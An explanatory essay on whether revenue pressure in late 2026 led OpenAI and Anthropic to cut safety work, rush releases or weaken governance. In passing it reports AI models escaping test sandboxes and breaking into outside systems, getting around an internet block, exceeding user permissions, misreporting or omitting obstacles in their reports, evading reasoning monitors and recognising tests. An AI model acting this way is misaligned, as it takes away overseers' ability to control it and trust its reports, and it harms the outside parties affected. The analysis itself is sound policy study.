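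AI laboratories know a good deal about each other because they publish their test scores side by side. The leaders were also close in late 2026. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 about equally on its capabilities index. In the model, a leader takes the fewest precautions when competitors are close and know a good deal about each other.

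### What would a cash shortage add?

The model doesn't include money, but a shortage of it could enter in two ways. First, it could raise *e*, because a company that might not survive second place would mind losing more. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same *e*, but only the second team's *e* matters in the calculation above. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the second team's *e* rises from 0.5 to 1 because it is running out of cash. The leader's best level of safety then falls from 0.6 to 0.3, even though the leader's own finances haven't changed.

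A shortage could also leave the company with less compute and so lower its capability. If this happened to the second team, the leader's advantage would grow and the leader could be more cautious, but if it happened to the leader, the race would become closer and more dangerous. So the model does not predict that a shortage always makes a race riskier.

The stakes of an ordinary release are also lower than in the model. The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic release models every few months and customers who leave can come back. A lab that loses one round misses a few months of extra sales, which suggests a low *e*. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was under pressure from investors but not close to running out of money.

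### Signs of haste in the autumn of 2026

Reports on both of OpenAI's main launches in autumn 2026 also described commercial pressure on the company. Bensinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that OpenAI was "scrambling to gain ground on Anthropic" among business customers when it released GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with known problems. It said the model was more likely than earlier ones to hide or disguise its reasoning, the step-by-step notes that people use to check what a model is doing. On the day of the launch, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", meaning that a smarter model does not necessarily act more as people intend. Seven weeks before the launch, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company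 that hosts AI models.

But Bensinger does not report that OpenAI brought the launch forward, and the company had added protections in the meantime. OpenAI says these included stricter isolation of the model during development and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it internally.

GPT-6.2 followed on November 17, the day before Anthropic sold its shares to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted how close the dates were and that OpenAI was raising money at the time. The article gives no reason for the timing. OpenAI may have wanted to draw attention away from Anthropic's listing, or the model may simply have been ready.

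According to The Indian Express, Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has to release ever more capable models to attract customers and increase revenue, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position. This confirms that management sees waiting as a commercial risk, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has ever hurried a release. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

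### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the clearest case of a laboratory giving up expected sales for a safety reason.

The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, in an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave untruthful reports of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse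 than the previous version in two unnamed safety evaluations.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up before a task is finished, which is an improvement customers care about. Jain told the Journal that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Commercial pressure could therefore affect a model well before anyone sets a release date, because the persistence customers want in an agent can also lead it to exceed its permissions.

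The decision came at an awkward time, because OpenAI was raising money and its annual developer conference, an obvious place to show a new model, was the next day. But its sales were surging after GPT-6, so it needed a new model less in late September than it would in November.

Safety was probably not the only consideration. Businesses might have stopped using an agent that ignored its instructions and misreported its work. After the Hugging Face attack, another incident could have cost OpenAI more than a month of extra sales would have brought in. Altman had also just backed a call from Anthropic's leadership to slow down the development of new models, so releasing a model that failed his own company's tests would have looked bad. The safety reason could still be true, but these other motives make the case weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if caution and profit clearly conflicted.

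### Pauses in training

OpenAI also stopped training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused part of the training of its most advanced models, including some for Astra, for two weeks. OpenAI wrote that it used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It held back some larger runs for future Astra versions longer and restarted the main one on August 28. These runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is trained on how well it did.

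The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It said the model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

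OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and will do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

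The pauses were short, and it is not clear that either delayed a product. GPT-6 Astra came out six days after the big training run restarted, and OpenAI has not said whether the pause delayed it. Even so, a company that put speed above everything else would have kept training while it fixed the flaws.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it waited longer, delaying the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft, The Indian Express reported. It also suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises after four of its models entered outsiders' systems without permission during tests. A stolen model would help competitors, so the security delay protected Anthropic's revenue as well as the public.

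Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He also notes that the company does not intend to slow its development alone and wants any slowdown to be industry-wide. This position fits the race model, in which a team that becomes more careful while its rivals don't is more likely to lose.

### What each kind of delay costs

A laboratory can hold back a finished model, stop training the next one, or release a model with some functions withheld. These choices affect revenue by different amounts and at different times.

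| | Example | What the laboratory loses | When it loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | GPT-6.1 Astra | The extra sales the model would have brought | At once |
| Delayed training | OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's month | Later sales, if the next model slips, and the cost of idle chips | Months later |
| Functions withheld | Cybersecurity work in GPT-6.2 Astra | Sales to customers who wanted those functions | At once, but only in part |

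A delayed release costs the most per week, because the laboratory has already paid for the model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due on an unspecified day in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, two and a half to seven weeks later. If the shelved model would have sold as well as GPT-6, OpenAI lost roughly $0.25 billion to $1.1 billion, or 2% to 8% of the $13 billion it expected to book in the fourth quarter. The loss was probably toward the lower end, because customers expect less from an update than from a new generation and OpenAI had a smaller model to sell in the meantime. That model, GPT-6.1 Sol, must already have been on the market, because IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol kept its prices.

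Delaying training does not reduce sales at first. If all the compute OpenAI used for research had stood idle for 11 days, the company would have wasted about $250 million at its 2025 rate of spending. The actual waste was a smaller share of its budget, because OpenAI paused only its most capable models and used a lot of compute to search for security flaws. Anthropic was short of compute for customers during much of 2026. If its delay fell in that period, it could have used the idle chips to serve them and might have earned more in the short run.

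Withholding some of a model's functions loses a lab the least revenue. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI planned to launch a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, but only for a small, separately approved group in its Daybreak program. Everyone else could buy the rest of the model on the first day. Restrictions can affect ordinary customers too. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it warned that its security checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", as Bensinger reported.

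A laboratory under pressure for revenue would therefore be expected to withhold functions from a model whenever doing so deals with the danger. This works when the danger is what a few customers might do with the model. It would not have worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model overstepped its instructions in everyday tasks and there was no separate function to remove.

### Did OpenAI rush GPT-6.2?

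GPT-6.2 is a better test than GPT-6.1 of how OpenAI behaves under pressure, because by mid-November the company's sales had stalled and its funding round was still incomplete. If OpenAI were going to shorten its tests or lower its standards to increase revenue, this would have been a likely time.

The length of the tests is not public. Neither Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's system card (the safety document it publishes with a model) nor the press coverage of the launch gives a figure. Training of OpenAI's most advanced models restarted on October 1, and GPT-6.2 came out 47 days later. If it went through any of that training, OpenAI had less than seven weeks to finish training and test the result. But OpenAI may have finished training the model before the pause. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI said in September it would find out what went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra and keep refining the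 underlying model. GPT-6.2 Astra could be the result, though OpenAI has not confirmed this.

OpenAI's own tests found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering requests they should refuse. The tests came early enough for OpenAI to adjust the models before release, though Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly solved.

Several outside groups also tested the models, and their results sometimes differed from OpenAI's and from each other's. On biological risks, OpenAI found little change since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. On hacking, the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

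The UK government's AI Security Institute placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier for hacking. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, the fastest taking 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute tested the model without its public safeguards and said its abilities probably go beyond what the results show. With more time, the testers might have settled some of these differences, but a short test is not the only possible cause. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test can mislead testers however long they have.

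It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI lowered its standards. It had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its permissions and misreporting its work. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving long tasks, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Leaving out obstacles is a milder form of misreporting. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at getting around monitoring of its reasoning.

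OpenAI may have corrected the serious faults and accepted a smaller one, as companies do with most products, or it may have applied a looser standard in November, when it needed sales, than in September, when it didn't. Scores for all three models on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on would largely show which explanation is right, but OpenAI has not named those evaluations.

### Did the shelved model cause the fourth-quarter miss?

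No report makes this connection. The Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2's reception, and the December article in Hindustan Times does not mention GPT-6.1. Bloomberg wrote that GPT-6.2 arrived nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier update, but did not link the release date to weak sales or to the cancellation.

A connection between revenue pressure and release timing is still plausible. An October release could have brought a second surge in revenue before the end of November, when OpenAI was about $12 billion short of its internal outlook. If GPT-6.1 Astra had added $5 billion to $8.5 billion to the run rate, as GPT-6 may have done, it would have closed about 40% to 70% of that gap.

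The dates of the forecasts make this less likely. OpenAI's year-end forecast of $70 billion became public eleven days after the company confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The forecast started from the end-of-September figure, so OpenAI probably completed it after deciding to shelve the model and had already allowed for an October without a new Astra. The internal outlook could be older, but it was probably a step toward the same $70 billion. If so, OpenAI missed a target that did not depend on GPT-6.1 Astra.

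## Does pressure for revenue reduce spending on safety?

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could see that it was giving up sales. Most safety spending is harder to see because it consists of researchers' time, chips and weeks of testing that a laboratory could use for something else. A laboratory that missed its revenue target could cut these without announcing it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so, but neither publishes enough to rule it out. The clearest retreats from earlier safety promises came while revenue was growing fast.

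### What the laboratories publish

Safety work costs a laboratory money in at least five ways, and the two companies have published figures for only some of them.

| Cost | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Safety and alignment workweeks rose 77% from January to September 2026, with no totals | None known |
| Compute for safety research | None known | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 |
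| Testing time before a release | None known | None known |
| Monitoring of models at work | About 20% extra compute on the work it covers | Counts of blocked actions, but no cost |
| Sales lost to refusals, withheld functions and delays | None known | None known |

The staff figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the monitoring cost.

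Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft IPO prospectus that Reuters saw, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

Anthropic's 6% figure for safety compute covers the week of July 13 to 20. The company counted alignment, interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it counted compute that helped safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

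Applying the 6% to the $5.9 billion or more that Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026 gives about $350 million, which is only 2% of revenue. This estimate leaves out salaries, and one week in July may not resemble the six months before it.

The share of compute used for safety can also change when the amount doesn't. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and then starts a training run that needs another 100. The safety share falls to 3%, although the safety researchers have as much compute as before. A pause in training has the opposite effect, so OpenAI's two pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 probably raised its safety share even before it did any extra safety work.

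Anthropic calls compute an imperfect measure because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

OpenAI's figure covers people, but without totals it does not show what share of researchers work on safety. OpenAI said that safety and alignment had the largest absolute increase of its major research areas, so their share of the work must have risen if they were no larger than the average area in January. OpenAI attributed the growth to new hires and to researchers who moved from other work. The count includes only documented work, so better record-keeping could explain part of the rise.

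Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. A model that follows instructions more exactly is both safer and easier to sell. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic argues in its prospectus that it needs more powerful AI to make AI safer. On that view, part of the cost of training a frontier model is safety spending. A laboratory that wanted to report higher safety spending could relabel capability projects as safety projects, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

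In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) urged companies to track how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital such as compute. They designed these measures to show how far AI has automated research, but they also wanted to know whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. For now, outside graders depend partly on what companies choose to tell them. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), for example, companies could describe their own practices to a panel of independent experts.

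### Why might a laboratory cut safety first?

The argument that a shortfall threatens safety work goes like this:

1. Nobody outside the company requires most safety research, so managers can reduce it when they like.
2. The cost comes now. The benefit comes late and is hard to see, because it usually consists of an accident that doesn't happen.
3. Managers who have missed a target cut whatever hurts the next few quarters least.
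4. They will therefore cut safety research before they cut sales staff or product development.

The first premise applies more to research than to testing, because company charters and some laws now limit which tests managers can skip. Anthropic's remark about unclear returns supports the second premise.

The third premise is the weak one, because cutting safety research would save a laboratory very little. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $12 billion below its internal outlook in November 2026. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025. If OpenAI spent 6% of its research compute on safety, the same share as Anthropic in July, stopping all of it would have saved about $500 million a year, or 4% of the gap. If its compute contracts are take-or-pay, OpenAI would still have owed that money and could only have used the chips for other work.

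Pressure is therefore more likely to affect staffing and testing time. Managers could move safety researchers to a product that is behind schedule, or give testers four weeks instead of six. Neither step needs a budget decision, and both could bring the next model to market sooner.

Monitoring is more exposed to revenue pressure than safety research is, because its cost grows with use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work and said it would not bill customers for it. In 2025 the company spent about $67 on inference for every $100 of revenue. If the system covered a tenth of that inference, it would cost OpenAI about $1.30 per $100 of revenue. If it covered all of it, it would cost about $13, and gross margin would fall from 33% to about 20%. That would matter to a company trying to improve its margins before a stock market listing.

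Monitoring can also slow training. If a monitor adds 20% to the compute a training run needs and uses the same chips, a 30-day run takes 36 days.

### Why might a laboratory protect it?

The opposite argument starts from the damage that a failure does to the business:

1. A serious failure costs a laboratory sales, contracts or its permission to operate.
2. Safety work makes such failures less likely.
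3. The losses are large enough, and would come soon enough, for managers to take them into account.
4. A laboratory that needs revenue will therefore keep paying for safety work.

Events in the summer of 2026 gave some support to the first premise. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused training and had to review what its agents had done and notify the organizations they had affected. The attack also contributed to a researcher's resignation from Anthropic that caught lawmakers' attention, according to the NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). OpenAI's sales still surged in the same quarter, so customers don't seem to have punished the company.

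The second premise is plausible for security work but harder to check for long-term research. The third depends on how long the managers expect the company to last, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose a laboratory could save $40 million by dropping some tests, but this would raise the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost it $5 billion in lost sales, the expected loss is $50 million, so the tests are worth keeping. But if the managers see a 30% chance that the company will run out of money before any accident happens, the expected loss falls to $35 million, and dropping the tests looks profitable.

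Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is close to running out of cash. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and OpenAI had about as much. A smaller laboratory with a year's cash would have more reason to gamble.

The example also leaves out harm to other people. If the accident would cost them $20 billion, dropping the tests adds $200 million to the expected harm. The laboratory's own calculation excludes that amount unless courts, regulators or customers make it pay. Even a rich, patient laboratory that had met its targets would therefore spend too little on preventing accidents whose cost falls mostly on others.

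### Which safety work do customers pay for?

Both arguments can be right about different kinds of work.

| Safety work | Who gains most | Is it at risk after a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, such as fewer false answers and agents that keep to their permissions | Customers | Hardly, because it helps sales |
| Security, such as resisting hidden instructions and protecting the model from theft | Customers and the laboratory | Hardly |
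| Monitoring of agents | Customers, the laboratory and outsiders | Somewhat, because the cost grows with use |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Outsiders | Somewhat, because refusals lose sales |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Outsiders | Somewhat, because tests take time |
| Long-term research on alignment and interpretability | Everyone, but later | Most of all |

A Fortune profile of Amodei made the commercial case for safety under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Its examples of trust problems included made-up answers and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. A bank that lets an agent handle its email has an obvious interest in preventing both. It has much less reason to care whether a model could help a stranger attack a power station, and it may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

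Some faults worry safety researchers far more than they worry buyers. GPT-6 Astra tends to hide its reasoning, which makes the model harder to check, but a customer who gets a correct answer may never notice.

The table is only a rough guide, because research can turn out to be unexpectedly useful. A method for finding out why a model misbehaves could help a laboratory fix a product next year, but managers have to decide whether to fund it before they know whether it will.

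### Scarce chips

Fast growth may threaten safety research more than a missed target does. A laboratory has already paid for most of its chips, so using them for safety research mainly costs it the revenue they could have earned elsewhere, which is probably higher when demand is growing fast.

When demand is strong, using compute for safety research has a high opportunity cost. If Anthropic had used the $350 million of compute that went to safety research to serve customers instead, it might have earned another $1.9 billion, at its first-half rate of $5.50 for each dollar spent on serving them. This is an upper estimate, because the customers it could not serve may have been less profitable than those it served. In a slump, some chips are idle, and safety researchers can use them almost for free.

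A slump in sales can leave chips spare for safety research, but capability researchers will ask for them too, because a laboratory that has just missed a target is eager for a better model. A slump also doesn't free any people, and managers may freeze hiring.

Anthropic measured its 6% safety share during its third-quarter compute shortage, and nobody outside the company knows whether the share was higher a year earlier. It was 12% for research that AI agents carried out, so the overall share could rise as agents take over more of the work. Safety might still fall behind. According to Khaleej Times, Anthropic warned in its public prospectus that using AI to speed up its research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety measures.

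### Did any cuts follow a missed target?

The table lists the main changes that outsiders have seen as good or bad for safety, along with each company's revenue situation at the time.

| Change | Date | Revenue at the time | Most likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolves its Superalignment team | May 2024 | Growing fast | Growth |
| OpenAI divides its Preparedness work among several teams | 2025 | Growing fast | Unclear |
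| OpenAI disbands its Mission Alignment team | Early 2026 | Several monthly targets missed | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause development | February 2026 | Growing fast | Rivals |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | August 2026 | Growth slowing, no public target | Security failures |
| OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | Around October 1, 2026 | Just after a surge | A dispute over information |

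Only the end of the Mission Alignment team came near a known miss, and no report connects the two.

The best evidence against a cut is that OpenAI's safety and alignment workweeks grew from January through the months when it missed several revenue targets. Those misses were probably small, but the much larger shortfall came in October and November, after OpenAI's figures end. Nothing published so far would show whether the company moved people away from safety that autumn.

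### The 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, so the promised compute would become a smaller share of its total as capacity grew. If capacity had grown tenfold by 2027, that share would have been 2%. OpenAI also set no yearly amounts, so it could have kept the promise while leaving most of the compute until the end.

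The team lasted less than a year. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who was central to its work, left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led the team with him, resigned soon afterward and publicly criticized the company's approach to safety. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Critics have since written that OpenAI turned down the team's requests for compute and gave it no plan for when the promised share would arrive. There is no public figure for how much compute the team used.

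No report attributes this to weak sales. ChatGPT was 18 months old and growing quickly, and it needed the same chips as a research team with no customers. Competition for scarce compute is therefore the most likely explanation, though this is an inference.

### Closed teams and growing work

OpenAI reorganized its safety work several more times. It set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team. By then OpenAI had divided the work among several teams overseen by one internal committee, a spokesperson told Obsolete for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

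In 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's Safety Systems team, announced in July that he was leaving, and Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics, left soon afterward.

Tom's Guide makes a reasonable case for placing safety staff among the people who build the models, since they can catch problems before anyone has made the important decisions. However, a separate team can push back when the builders want to release something. Pressure for revenue strengthens the argument for a separate team, because a safety researcher who reports to a product manager is easier to reassign when the product is late, and the company can do this without announcing that it has closed a safety team.

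Team closures are poor evidence of lower safety spending. OpenAI disbanded a team and lost several safety leaders in 2026, yet its recorded safety work grew by more than three quarters. A company can also spend more on safety while giving safety concerns less weight in its decisions.

Some of the people who left in October made roughly that complaint. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He argued that rules and laws were not enough and that the companies had to change their culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz agreed with him about OpenAI. He thought Anthropic's culture was better but wrote that much of its staff does not share it.

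The three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said the company had punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said it agreed with the recommendations they had published, including continued work with outside researchers. Neither side mentioned money. Losing three people hardly changes a budget, but the researchers warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues more cautious. If so, OpenAI could get less safety work from the same spending.

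### Advertising

Pressure for revenue can affect safety without any cut in spending, by changing what a company wants from its models. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had confided their medical fears and relationship troubles to the chatbot, and that a company that depended on advertising would be tempted to shape their behavior to keep them using it, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

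OpenAI planned its advertising before the shortfalls of 2026, but the more the company falls short elsewhere, the more it needs advertising to succeed. Safety staff might then have to argue against features that earn money, which is harder than asking for more chips.

### Growth and rivals at Anthropic

Anthropic expanded its safety work in August 2026, as its growth was slowing, by moving about 150 product engineers from building features that bring in sales to security, reliability and privacy. The most likely reason is its models' break-ins during tests that summer. Business customers ask for all three kinds of work, so the transfer supports the view that laboratories protect safety work that helps sales. It provides little evidence about research on risks to other people.

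Anthropic's retreat on its scaling policy is a better example of commercial pressure. According to Sarah Myers West in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, Anthropic had pledged under the policy to stop building models whose capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the commitment to pause with published, nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases.

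Anthropic had loosened the policy once before. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered its score from 2.2 to 1.9. The Substack essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that each change came at a higher valuation, and that the last came in the month Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. This is a weak argument because Anthropic's valuation rose throughout those years, so almost any decision would fit the pattern. The $30 billion round does show that Anthropic was not short of money when it gave up the pledge.

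Competition explains the change better, because a laboratory that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals however healthy its accounts are. Anthropic hinted at this again in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it expected its figures, including the compute split, to shift if laboratories agreed to slow down together. It didn't say in which direction, but safety would presumably get a larger share of compute.

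Rivals can also push each other toward more caution. On September 12 Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access to its models and practices. OpenAI's sales were surging, so the promise required little sacrifice. Balesni, one of three researchers OpenAI dismissed a few weeks later, feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR, one of those evaluators. OpenAI says it still intends to bring in outside evaluators.

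## Who can hold a laboratory to its safety plans when money is short?

Outside evaluators can publish a warning, but they cannot make a laboratory act on it. Most of the people who can are inside the company, and a shortage of money would reduce their influence or give them reasons to overlook departures from its safety plans. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet been short enough of money to test this.

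| Safeguard | Who can use it | Would a shortage of money weaken it? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit duty | Shareholders, in court | Yes, because directors can argue that the company has to survive | No known suit against either company |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five trustees, through board seats | Somewhat, because founders and staff can overrule it | No known clash with management |
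| Anthropic's founders' share | Any four of seven founders | Yes, once the company has to raise money | Too new to judge |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its directors and safety committee | Probably, before a stock market listing | An earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023, then reversed itself |
| Written safety frameworks | The laboratory itself | Yes, through clauses about competitors | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |
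| State AI laws | State officials | No, but the fines are small | California's since January 2026, New York's from January 2027 |

### What does a public benefit corporation have to weigh?

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

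The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes this status as requiring Anthropic to prioritize its mission, but the law only requires directors to balance the three interests and does not rank them. A director can therefore claim to have struck the right balance either by delaying a model because it might be dangerous or by releasing it because the company would otherwise run out of cash and leave the field to less careful rivals.

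Public benefit corporation status therefore mainly permits companies to pursue a mission. Michael Dorff, a specialist in business law at UCLA, says in HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations* that it lets sincere companies do this without fear of being sued. It does much less to stop a company that wants to put other goals ahead of its mission.

Only shareholders can sue over how a company balances profit against its public benefit, so a member of the public who fears a dangerous model would first have to buy enough shares. In a private company they would need at least 2% of the shares, but in a listed company shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's offer price of $83 that is about 24,000 shares, whereas 2% of the company would have cost more than $20 billion. The listing therefore gave thousands of investors the right to sue. Such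 cases are hard to win, because courts generally accept a decision by informed directors with no personal conflict unless nobody of sound judgment would have made it.

Shareholders would also have little evidence to work with. A Delaware public benefit corporation has to report to them on its public purpose only every other year, and it can keep the report private.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

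Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to help hold the company to its mission. The trust has five trustees who own no Anthropic stock, and it holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The company's seven co-founders hold another special share, Class F, through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose.

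News reports disagree about whether Anthropic's trust picks three or four of the company's seven directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains why. The trust elects three directors on its own, and shareholders, in practice the founders, elect three. The trust also nominates the seventh, but to appoint or remove that person it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

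A decision needs four of the seven votes. If the three directors elected by the founders oppose the trust, it can win only with the seventh, whom the founders' committee has approved. The founders cannot choose that director alone either, so a serious dispute could leave the board deadlocked, which favors the managers because they go on running the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, and the seventh director would probably decide whether the board could do so.

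The people who can overrule the trust have also changed. The original design gave this power to a supermajority of stockholders, and the required supermajority was to grow over time, as the trust's designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together.

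That protects better against outside investors, but employees have money at stake too. Much of their pay is in shares, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reported that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. If a missed target halved the share price and the trust's directors wanted to hold back a model that might restore it, employees would be voting on a decision that affected their own savings. Some might still side with the trust, since some Anthropic employees have publicly asked the company to slow down.

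The trustees' backgrounds also matter. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the trust added the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke in July 2026 and Stubbs in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who are not specialists would depend on management, which they are supposed to check, to tell them how dangerous a model is.

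### Does founder control protect safety?

The case for founder control is that shareholders who want better results next quarter cannot replace the directors, so the founders can delay a product or turn down business without losing their jobs. Anthropic told investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests.

Anthropic has made some choices that put safety ahead of revenue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* mentions the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and the decision not to build image and video generators. Anthropic says the second choice kept compute free for research and safety. That example is weaker, because a company that cannot serve all its existing customers has a good commercial reason to stay out of a new market.

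The founders have also pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, which reduces but does not remove their personal gain from a higher share price. Each founder's reported holding, including some stock options, was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so each would keep about $4 billion.

The argument against founder control is that it also protects founders from shareholders who want more caution. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, told HeadTopics that the public benefit structure might help balance safety and growth, but that founder control leaves "no avenue for public accountability through shareholder activism".

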